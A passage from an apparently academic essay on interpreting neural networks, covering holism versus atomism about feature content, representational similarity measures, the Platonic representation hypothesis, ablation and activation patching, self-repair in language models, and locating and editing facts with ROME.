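We therefore can't settle the question from the SAEs' disagreements alone, but it would help to know how later layers use the region. If some later neurons applied their ReLUs to particular directions within it, the network would treat those directions differently from the rest, and an SAE that found other axes would have missed them. If rotating the axes made no difference to how later layers used the region, we would have no more reason to choose one set of axes than we had to choose u1 and u2 over v1 and v2.

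## Whether a feature's content depends on other features

Even if we knew which directions a network used, we would still have to find out what each one meant. The same direction can represent different things in different networks, and two networks could represent the same thing, such as fur, along directions that have no numbers in common. So a feature's content could depend on the features around it even if the feature were easy to identify as a direction.

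*Atomism* is the view that a state could have its meaning regardless of what other states exist. If atomism is true, a network whose only feature was one for fur could still represent fur. *Holism* is the view that what a state means depends on its relations to many other states. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a holist reading of language models. On the definition he uses, relations among all or many of a language's expressions are "constitutive" of what they mean.

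The claim that a feature's content depends on other features is stronger than the claim that other features helped produce that content. Training adjusts a network's features together, so they help cause one another, and an atomist can accept that. Similarly, someone might learn what wolves are by hearing that they are like dogs, then forget about dogs and still think about wolves.

### State-space semantics

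One objection to holism is that if the content of every state depends on all the others, two people who disagree about anything seem to mean different things by every word. Holists often reply that the meanings can still be similar, and in the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland promoted a way to measure how similar they are. In his *state-space semantics*, each dimension of a space stands for some property, and a concept is a region of the space. A simplified space for faces might have three dimensions, one of them for the width of the nose, and faces that look alike are close together. Churchland thought the space people actually use for faces probably has at least twenty dimensions.

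Fodor and Lepore (1999) object in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that we can't infer anything about meaning from how close two points are until we know what the space's dimensions are. If we replace the dimension for nose width with one for the weight of the face's owner, different faces end up close together.

The dimensions also need content of their own. If "apple" means what it does partly because of where it lies on a dimension for redness, that dimension can't get its meaning from where apples lie on it. A second space could supply the meaning, but its dimensions would raise the same problem. Churchland answered that the dimensions get their content from causal relations to the world, so the redness dimension is about redness because of how red things affect it. Fodor and Lepore ask why "dog" shouldn't get its content from dogs in the same way. If it did, its position in the space would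 not give it its meaning.

They also ask how we could compare people whose spaces have different dimensions. Suppose you have a view about how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, and your friend has never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that your friend's lacks, so the distance between your concept of Nebraska and your friend's is undefined.

### Comparing distances within each network

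Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare two networks using only distances within each one. They ran both networks on the same inputs, measured the distance between each network's activations for every pair of inputs, and correlated the two lists of distances.

Suppose that network A has two hidden neurons and network B has three, and that their activations for three pictures are as follows:

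| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Wolf | (3, 0) | (6, 1, 2) |
| Car | (0, 6) | (0, 4, 2) |
| Distance from dog to wolf | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from dog to car | 6 | 6 |
| Distance from wolf to car | 6.7 | 6.7 |

No neuron in B behaves like a neuron in A, but the distances are identical. Laakso and Cottrell applied the method to networks they had trained to classify colours. The networks encoded their inputs differently and had different numbers of hidden neurons, but their hidden layers developed similar patterns of distances. Neuroscientists use the same idea to compare brains with models, because a table of distances "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons", as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains.

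Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's method a "decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a *neural* space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a *semantic* space is a property such as redness. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, so they might have shown that two networks are in similar states, but it would take a further argument to show that states similar in this way have similar contents.

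Fodor and Lepore support this with an example about rocks. Two people might place rocks identically on dimensions for hardness, colour and weight, but one also has a dimension for being alive and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. It is doubtful that the two have similar concepts of a rock, although their concepts match on every dimension they share.

They doubt that the method works even for neural states. Suppose that a pattern in a group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If we put the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, into a bigger brain, the pattern might not cause flight or anything else. They also see a dilemma in how to individuate neurons. If we individuate them by their connections, we get holism about neurons, because each depends on the others. If we individuate them anatomically, two brains with the same neurons may have no functional states in common.

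In this reply, Fodor and Lepore assume that Churchland must fit a smaller space inside a larger one, and their rock and flight examples both depend on what happens when we add dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell's method doesn't require this, so that part of the reply doesn't apply to it. But Fodor and Lepore's main objection still holds, because nothing in the table above indicates that the three points represent a dog, a wolf and a car; we know that only because we chose the pictures.

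Distances between activations also depend on the scale of each neuron. In the exclusive-or network, h1 and h2 have activations (1, 0) when one input is on and (2, 1) when both are, so the two points are 1.41 apart. In the rescaled version, where h2's activation is three times as large, they are 3.16 apart. The activations for no inputs on and one input on are still 1 apart. Comparing the two versions by their distances would therefore reveal a difference that doesn't affect what either network does.

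Fodor and Lepore have a more general worry about replacing sameness of meaning with similarity. We understand "brown dog" and "brown cat" because "brown" contributes the same meaning to both. Similarity is too loose for this because it isn't transitive. Cats are similar to leopards, and leopards are similar to explosions in being dangerous, but the meaning of "cat" is not similar to the meaning of any part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage".

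### Whether sparse autoencoders refute holism

Grindrod and two co-authors argued in earlier work that language models represent meaning holistically. Their simplest case is Word2vec, a network from 2013 that learned to predict a missing word from the words around it. It represents each word as a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. The individual numbers have no clear interpretation, so a word seems to get its meaning from how similar its list is to other words' lists. Grindrod thinks this is also true of today's language models.

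He and his co-authors answer Fodor and Lepore's question about different spaces by treating meaning as something many spaces can represent. Two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this account, the network of similarities among words is what matters, and the dimensions are only a way to record it.

Sparse autoencoders seem to challenge the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. If a model represents "king" by combining features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, we could explain the word's meaning by those features, without mentioning "queen" or "prince". Grindrod calls this the *feature composition view*.

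One argument for this view is that an autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding its latents together, so the latents must be parts of what the activation means. Grindrod answers with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and we could rebuild the words from them, but a strip is not part of a word's meaning. He is right, and Korznikov and colleagues' results support his point, since their autoencoders rebuilt activations well from directions that stayed close to their random starting values.

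Grindrod then looks at what the latents represent. When one small model processes "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, four latents account for nearly all the activation. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The latent for "grow" contributes most of the activation, so this breakdown explains little about what "growing" means. In a random sample of 25 latents from Gemma 2 2B, he finds labels such as roofing materials, video compression standards and pilot credentials, which are too specific to be the basic components of other meanings.

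This is reasonable evidence against the feature composition view, though it rests on a small sample and on automatic labels, which are often inaccurate. Grindrod could have relied more on Leask and colleagues' work. He sets it aside because it concerns "just two SAEs", but their paper reports ten, including a series of eight that they trained on GPT-2. They found no canonical set of latents to serve as basic meanings, which counts against the view, but the way they broke up the Einstein latent looks very much like composition.

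Grindrod suggests that the way researchers build autoencoders fits atomism better, because it produces a flat list of labeled directions with little information about how they are related. But the lack of this information is not evidence that the directions are unrelated. He himself discusses absorption, in which what activates one latent depends on which other latents the dictionary contains.

He concludes that features belong in the holist's network alongside words, since features with similar meanings also tend to lie close together. This is the weakest part of his argument, because an atomist would expect the same pattern. Similar features will be close if closeness makes them mean what they do, but also if each gets its content separately, say from what activates it, and training then places features with similar contents near each other. Removing the autoencoder's challenge therefore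 leaves holism possible but gives us no reason to prefer it to atomism.

The only obstacle Grindrod worries about is that the features might not be countable. Between any two directions there is a third, so there might be infinitely many features, and he doubts that we could then describe them as a network of nodes. He replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so the features are probably at least partly discrete.

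However, countability is the wrong condition. The fractions are countable, although there is always another fraction between any two. Having infinitely many nodes is also no obstacle in principle, since we can define a distance between every pair of points on a line without listing them. Grindrod needs a reason to count some directions as features and not others. Intuitions about salt are a weak basis for that choice in a paper that sets out to learn about meaning from how language models work. It would be better to amplify the halfway direction and see what the model writes. Some halfway points probably have a meaning. If a network arranged the hours around a circle, the point between two and three o'clock could well stand for half past two.

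### Whether separately trained networks have the same geometry

If relations determine content, networks that represent the same things should have the same relations among their states. Lässig's experiments with handwritten digits support this on a small scale. He trained a second network to identify one of a digit network's ten output neurons from a table of the similarities among them. It was right about 75% of the time for networks trained with dropout and about 25% for the others. Accuracy dropped substantially when Lässig hid the other nine neurons' similarities to one another, so those relations help to identify the tenth, as a holist would expect.

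The method also worked across networks with different hidden layers. But Lässig compared each network with others whose labels he already knew, so he showed only that relations can determine which of ten given labels belongs to a neuron.

For large models, the best-known claim is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, researchers give many images to one model and their captions to another, then compare how the first model arranges the images with how the second arranges the captions.

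Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the usual scores rise with the size of the models even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width. Several common scores depend on the covariances between the models' dimensions, and on a limited number of inputs these are never exactly zero. For unrelated data of a standard form, the expected sum of the squared covariances is

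d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With 1,001 inputs, this comes to 10 for two models with 100 dimensions each and 1,000 for two models with 1,000 each. After the usual normalisation, the chance score still grows roughly in proportion to d/n.

Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

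Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairs, so that each image goes with the wrong caption, and recalculating the highest score each time. They use these shuffled scores to set a threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, for example, they change real scores of 0.2 or less to 0 and rescale higher scores so that 0.3 becomes 0.125 and 1 stays at 1. The correction removed most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall geometry, but agreement about neighbours remained. If a picture of a dog has certain pictures as its nearest neighbours in one model, their captions tend to be the nearest neighbours of its caption in the other. The distances to those neighbours did not agree in the same way.

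Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on *local* relations. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that this conclusion confuses two differences between the scores. The neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, whereas the overall scores are global and depend on numerical relations such as distances or correlations. To separate these differences, You's team needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

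They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. For the dog, wolf and car, the tree links the dog to the wolf and the dog to the car, and leaves out the longest link, between the wolf and the car. The tree would be the same if the distances were 1, 50 and 50.5. The score is the proportion of links that two models' trees share.

By this measure, models agreed globally as well as locally, and the agreement generally increased with their capacity. You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. This weakened both the agreement and its tendency to increase with capacity.

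We should be careful with the strictest version of this test. A link whose length differs by 1% keeps 99% of its weight at the most tolerant of the three settings, about 37% at the middle one, and practically none at the strictest. Scores have to fall as the setting gets stricter, and a flat trend at the strictest one may mean only that hardly any links pass. Still, the result agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found about local distances. Rescaling may be part of the explanation, since tripling h2 changed some distances in the exclusive-or network but did not change any point's nearest neighbour.

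This supports Grindrod's version of holism, which identifies meanings by their neighbours, and counts against a version that relies on exact distances. It doesn't show that neighbours determine content, since two models could also have the same neighbours because both respond to the same world. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly warn that comparing tables of distances can lead researchers to incorrect conclusions about the mechanisms behind them. All these measures also need someone to specify which point in one model corresponds to which point in the other, and the agreement disappears if we shuffle the captions.

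### Seven days on a circle

Suppose nobody tells us which points correspond, and a network represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. (Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days in a circle, though real models may not space them evenly.) If the circle has a radius of 1, the straight-line distance is 0.87 between days one step apart, 1.56 between days two steps apart, and 1.95 between days three steps apart.

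We can now move the labels around without changing any of these distances. "Monday" can go on any of the seven points. "Tuesday" must then go on one of the two points next to it, and that choice fixes where the other days go. This gives 7 × 2 = 14 labellings that fit the distances perfectly. Neighbours and spanning trees can't narrow these down, because we work them out from the distances.

This problem is more serious than the one about structurally identical nodes. We couldn't say which of those nodes was which, but that made no difference to what the network did. The difference between a Monday feature and a Thursday feature does affect content, since a model that confuses the two days gives wrong answers.

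An asymmetry in the pattern would reduce the number of labellings that fit it. Suppose that Saturday and Sunday are closer together than any other pair, because people write similar things about them. Only two labellings then fit, the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday. If Friday is also closer to Saturday than Monday is to Sunday, only the correct labelling fits.

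But we can say that "only one labelling fits" only if we already know that the labels are days and how similar the days are to each other. Without that knowledge, an irregular pattern shows only that each point has a unique position in it. Seven musical notes or seven employees might have the same pattern of similarities.

Lässig's digits form an irregular pattern, but he still needed labelled networks to say which neuron stood for 3. He also tried to work out which pixel each input neuron received, using only the similarities among the neurons' outgoing weights. He predicted each pixel's distance from the centre of the image fairly well, accounting for 84% of the variance in networks trained without dropout. Rotating the image by a quarter turn or flipping it doesn't change that distance, so this result doesn't show that he could tell left from right using the similarities.

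The network's outputs provide another kind of evidence. Suppose some later layer moves each point one step round the circle when the prompt asks for the following day. We then know which way the week runs, which rules out the mirror images but leaves seven labellings. To choose among them, we need to know which point, when activated, makes the model write "Monday".

Inputs can also determine which point represents which day, because the word "Monday" activates one point and not the others. We wouldn't need to trace all seven words, because once we know which points "Monday" and "Tuesday" activate, the order of the days around the circle determines the other five. Relations among features can therefore determine much of their content, as long as something outside the pattern identifies some of the features first.

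An atomist will repeat Fodor and Lepore's question here. If a causal link to the word "Monday" gives one point its content, why shouldn't similar links give the other six theirs? In this example they could, since each day has its own word. The circle would then result from the points' contents and not help determine them. The holist has a better case with features deep in a network that neither respond to nor promote any single word. But even these features have indirect causal links to inputs and outputs, and the holist would have to show that those links don't determine the features' content without their relations to other features.

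Shea holds that content depends partly on inputs and outputs and partly on the circumstances in which the system developed. On his view, a network's states have their contents partly because of what the network learned to do during training. This would explain why the points on the circle represent days and not notes. It also means that two networks with identical weights could differ in content if only one had been trained, much as Putnam's two thinkers differed in content because of their surroundings.

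### Features that exist only in combination

The circle also shows that some features need more than one direction. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate can't distinguish them. Rotating the axes would also change every day's coordinates. The smallest part that represents the days is therefore the plane. This fits Joshi and colleagues' definition of a feature as a subspace, and it puts the relations between the two coordinates inside the feature. A sparse autoencoder might instead learn a separate latent for each day, but a list of the seven latents wouldn't show which days are next to each other.

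Other contents depend on how features combine. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If a network represents this scene by adding a duck direction to a capybara direction, it gets the same sum for a capybara perched on a duck. Cognitive scientists use the term *binding problem* for the difficulty of keeping track of what goes with what.

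One solution is to transform each animal's direction before adding them:

scene = A·(animal on top) + B·(animal underneath)

Here A and B are two fixed matrices, so a duck on top and a duck underneath contribute different directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates *echo features*. They expect that a sparse autoencoder would have a separate latent for each, and that we would need to know the matrices to recognise that both are about ducks. Echoes might also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is often not the best for steering it. If a model has separate directions for toxic language in the current word and in the previous one, a researcher might find one and leave the other in place. Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as a hypothesis and have not observed it.

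Smolensky proposed another solution in 1990, the *tensor product representation*. It gives each item, or *filler*, one vector and each position, or *role*, another, and multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. Take these vectors:

cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1)

subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1)

"Cats" as the subject gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and "dogs" as the object gives (0, 0, 1, −1). Their sum, (1, 1, 1, −1), represents "cats chase dogs" if we leave out the verb. "Dogs chase cats" gives (1, −1, 1, 1), so the order is no longer lost. We can also recover the subject from (1, 1, 1, −1) if we multiply each half by (1, 1) entry by entry, add the results within each half and divide by 2. This gives (1, 0), the vector for "cats".

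In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn something equivalent. They trained networks to read a list of letters, compress it into a vector, and write the list in reverse. They then fitted a formula to the vectors. The formula multiplies filler vectors by role vectors, adds the products, and passes the sum through one further matrix. They gave the formula's vectors to the part of the network that writes the answer.

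The result depended on how they defined the roles. When a letter's role combined its position from the left with its position from the right, the network still wrote the whole list correctly at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten training runs. Roles based only on position from the right did nearly as well, which makes sense for a task that starts with the last letter. Roles based only on position from the left did poorly, as did a formula that recorded which letters were present but not their positions. Extra parameters alone don't explain the success, because a scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the scheme that combined both positions, which had only 21.

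McCoy and colleagues report that similar formulas fit seven large language models. They also edited a model's vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that it behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula they fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked on such sentences. This last result would be surprising if the models used an unrelated direction for every pairing of a word with a role.

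These results strongly support the claim that the vectors have this kind of structure, but they don't identify one correct set of roles. A formula that uses positions counted from both ends can reproduce one that uses only positions counted from the left, so its success doesn't prove that the network uses both. McCoy and colleagues also chose the possible roles themselves, and they don't claim that the networks actually multiply fillers by roles.

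If they are right, "cats" contributes the same thing to every sentence in which it has the same role, and something systematically related when its role changes. This is close to what Fodor and Lepore required of "brown", and it differs from Smolensky's earlier example, in which the pattern for coffee changed with its container. It is not yet atomism, because a filler could contribute the same thing everywhere and still get its content from its relations to other fillers.

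The formula also doesn't determine a unique vector for each filler. Doubling every filler vector and halving every role vector leaves all their products unchanged. More generally, we can rotate or stretch the whole set of filler vectors and adjust the formula's final matrix to compensate, without changing how well the formula fits. So although the same "cats" recurs across sentences, we can't say which numbers represent it until we have fixed the axes for the other fillers too.

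## Testing by intervention whether a function is local

Researchers can test what a network can still do when a component is disabled, without first settling what that component represents. Many use ablation and similar experiments to argue that a function is *local*, meaning that a particular component carries it out.

If a function is local to a component, changing that component should change the function, and changing other components should not. Both results should hold across contexts, including different prompts and different states of the rest of the network.

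The second prediction can't cover every other component, because a function may need something from elsewhere. A calculator stops adding without its battery, even though the battery doesn't do the adding. The prediction is more useful for components that might be doing the same job. The third prediction matters most for individuation, because if the effect of changing a component depends on what surrounds it, the effect isn't a fact about that component alone.

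### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To ablate a component, researchers replace its activation with another value. *Zero ablation* uses 0, *mean ablation* uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its activation on another input, chosen at random.

The choice can change the result even in the exclusive-or network, where the output is h1 − 2·h2. In that network, h2 is 1 for one of the four possible inputs and 0 for the other three, so its mean activation is 0.25.

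| Value put in place of h2 | Output for (1, 1), normally 0 | Output for (0, 1), normally 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 (mean ablation) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 (resampled from an input other than (1, 1)) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (resampled from (1, 1)) | 0 | −1 |

Zero ablation suggests that h2 plays no part in the answer for (0, 1), while mean ablation suggests that it does. Each method assumes something about the rest of the network. Zero ablation assumes that later components treat 0 as the absence of a signal, which is true of h2 but would be false of a neuron whose activation is normally about 5. Mean ablation uses a more typical value, but one that may never occur, like 0.25 here. Resample ablation uses only real activations, but it can combine them in ways that no input would. For example, if we run the network on (0, 1) but give h2 its activation from (1, 1), h1 and h2 are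 both 1.

### Activation patching and causal tracing

*Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run of a network into another. Resample ablation is one example, but researchers can also choose the two runs carefully and copy in either direction. Copying from a damaged run into a normal one tests whether the network needs the component's normal activation. Copying from a normal run into a damaged one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer.

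*Causal tracing* is a test of the restoring kind. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find out which parts of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recall facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
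2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noisy subject but put back one activation from the clean run, and let the rest of the network continue from there.

The *total effect* is how far the probability of the right answer falls from the first run to the second. The *indirect effect* of a component is how far that probability rises from the second run to the third. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.4.

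Across 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the blocks of neurons recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention heads only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues held the blocks of neurons there in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so those layers seem to work through the blocks that follow.

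The indirect effects of different components don't have to add up to the total effect, so 8.7 out of 18.6 shouldn't be read as the share of the fact that is stored in one place. Hu and colleagues point out that patching results can also vary with how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output.

### Two neurons that back each other up

Suppose two neurons, a and b, each copy an input x, which is either 0 or 1. A third neuron, c, computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output is a + b − c. If we write s for a + b, the output is s − ReLU(s − 1), which always equals x.

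| Input and intervention | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, ablate a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1, ablate a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, ablate a but hold c at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 0, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0, set a to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating either neuron a or neuron b alone changes nothing, so someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. The restoring test leads to the opposite conclusion, because with x = 0 as the corrupted run, putting back either neuron's clean activation restores the whole output. The two indirect effects add up to 2, although the total effect is 1.

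Researchers also measure a component's *direct effect*, which is how much the output changes when they change that component and hold every other one at its original value. The direct effect of removing a is a drop of 1, because c still subtracts 1.

We can divide the credit using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages what each neuron adds over every order in which the neurons could be added. Whichever of a and b comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets one half. This division is fair, but the average hides how each neuron's effect depends on the other. Removing a changes the output by 0 when b is present and by 1 when b is absent, never by one half.

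### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues found a similar backup in GPT-2 Small in 2022. If a text mentions Anna and Tom and ends with "Tom gave a book to", the model should predict "Anna". Attention heads called name movers copy the right name. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other heads began to copy it instead. They suspected that dropout caused this, since it trains a network to work without some of its parts.

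McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they used resample ablation on one layer at a time and compared the layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred next token with the total effect of ablating the layer. In most layers the total effect was smaller. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt whatever uses its output.

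Two responses partly offset the loss. When the researchers ablated the heads in layer 18, for example, the heads in layer 20 contributed more. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The late blocks behave like c, which stops subtracting once a is gone, whereas the heads in layer 20 add something they weren't adding before.

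Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several models on ordinary text, not only prompts about facts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

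Some of this repair came from rescaling, not from a reaction in any later head or neuron. Before a transformer turns its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so dividing by the new size makes the remaining contributions larger than they were before. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rescaling multiplies what remains by 1.02. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

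Rushing and Nanda estimate that this adjustment makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The adjustment also depends on the kind of ablation. On the tokens that one head supported most strongly, the vector got smaller 90.66% of the time with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's score even though the head had been supporting it. In such cases, the "repair" is a side effect of the experiment. They warn more generally that ablation may put a model into states that no input could produce.

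They also doubt that backup heads are a separate kind of head, because these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. Perhaps all these heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and the earlier ones usually act on it first. If so, "backup" describes a head's relation to certain other heads during one task. Some heads may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that the model didn't seem to compensate for ablating heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated pattern.

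Researchers have since asked how much of the repair is a new response and how much is a weakening of existing opposition. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) favours the second explanation. It argues that some heads in the intact model already oppose the answer that others promote, so they have less to oppose when those others are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in one experiment on Pythia-410M, a small language model. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and the opposition from suppressing heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from those ten heads to the backup heads didn't trigger the backup response, so the backup heads weren't simply reacting to losing that direct input.

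Whole layers can also oppose each other in this way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of the seven families of language models studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added, even without ablation. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, and when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. So what a layer adds to the residual stream may not be what later layers receive. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern but does have backup heads, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair.

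Backup also makes components hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of ablating each one alone. Eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups ranked above other heads only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers then removed the three main name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown, and the backups ranked above other heads 94% of the time.

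Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced the area in both halves, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to that region the birds regain their song. The birds' recovery takes time, whereas self-repair in a language model happens within a single run, without changing its weights. In all these cases, though, the result of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

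### Where a language model keeps a fact

The longest dispute about locality in language models is over whether particular neurons store facts. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a block of neurons works like a set of keys and values. Neurons in its first layer respond to patterns in the text, and the second layer then makes certain next words more likely. Dai and colleagues went further in 2022, claiming that *knowledge neurons* store particular facts, such as the capital of Canada. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls this an ambitious claim. The patterns Geva and colleagues had found were shallow, such as periods of time that end with the letter "a".

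Meng and colleagues tried to change facts in GPT-2 XL by editing the neurons that Dai's method picked out. Afterwards, the model preferred the new, false answer in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit. Dai and colleagues had developed the method on BERT, a different sort of model, so this experiment may not be a fair test of their results. But it doesn't support the idea that GPT-2 XL keeps each fact in a few neurons.

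Meng and colleagues had more success treating a whole weight matrix as the store. Their method, ROME, uses the activations that a subject produces inside a block of neurons as the key. It searches for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that the key produces that vector.

A small example shows how one matrix can hold facts that we can change separately. Suppose the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for Big Ben is (0, 1). The first column of the matrix then gives the output for the Space Needle, and the second gives the output for Big Ben. We can replace the first column and move the Space Needle to Paris without moving Big Ben. But if a third landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8), its output shifts by 60% of the change. How cleanly we can edit one fact therefore depends on the keys of the others. (ROME uses statistics about typical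 keys to limit the interference.)

On a test set of 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one essentially every time. It also did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

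We can change this network's response to one proposition while leaving its responses to most others nearly unchanged. This is roughly what Ramsey and colleagues meant by functional discreteness when they argued that a network with distributed memory has no discrete state for each proposition. The edited state isn't quite a belief, however, because an edit that changes how the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle doesn't change how it completes the reversed sentence, which starts from the city.

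Meng and colleagues also took their edits to confirm causal tracing, because edits generalised best in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were strongest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this compares averages across facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, then an edit to a given layer should work best on the facts that tracing places in that layer.

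They tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. Yet edits to layer 6 worked no better on facts with strong tracing effects there (the correlation was −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

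The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The last layer's failures probably produce much of the 94.7%, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, with three other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation, and it explained the most when the edit, like the tracing, used a noisy version of the subject.

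Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit can then override a fact from a layer that had nothing to do with storing it. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If that is right, the layer that holds a particular fact may be an accident of training, and tracing where a run carries information about the fact is different from finding where an edit can change what the model says.

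Layers may also be the wrong unit in which to look for facts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) draw on work that edits or intervenes on individual layers, and conclude that layers are too coarse a unit to divide a network reliably. They add that some representations may span several layers. A fact could be local to a unit that neither tracing nor editing has yet identified.

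### A patch that works through an idle pathway

If features are directions, researchers can patch a direction instead of a whole component, changing only the part of a layer's activations that lies along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can make a network behave as if a feature had changed, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce its output. The effect can come through a *dormant* pathway, one that could affect the output but is normally idle.

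Suppose a layer has three units, p, q and r, where p and r copy a binary input x, q is always 0, and the output is 2q + r. Whether x is 0 or 1, the output equals r, because p is unused and q adds 0. Reading the layer along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives p + q, which always equals x.

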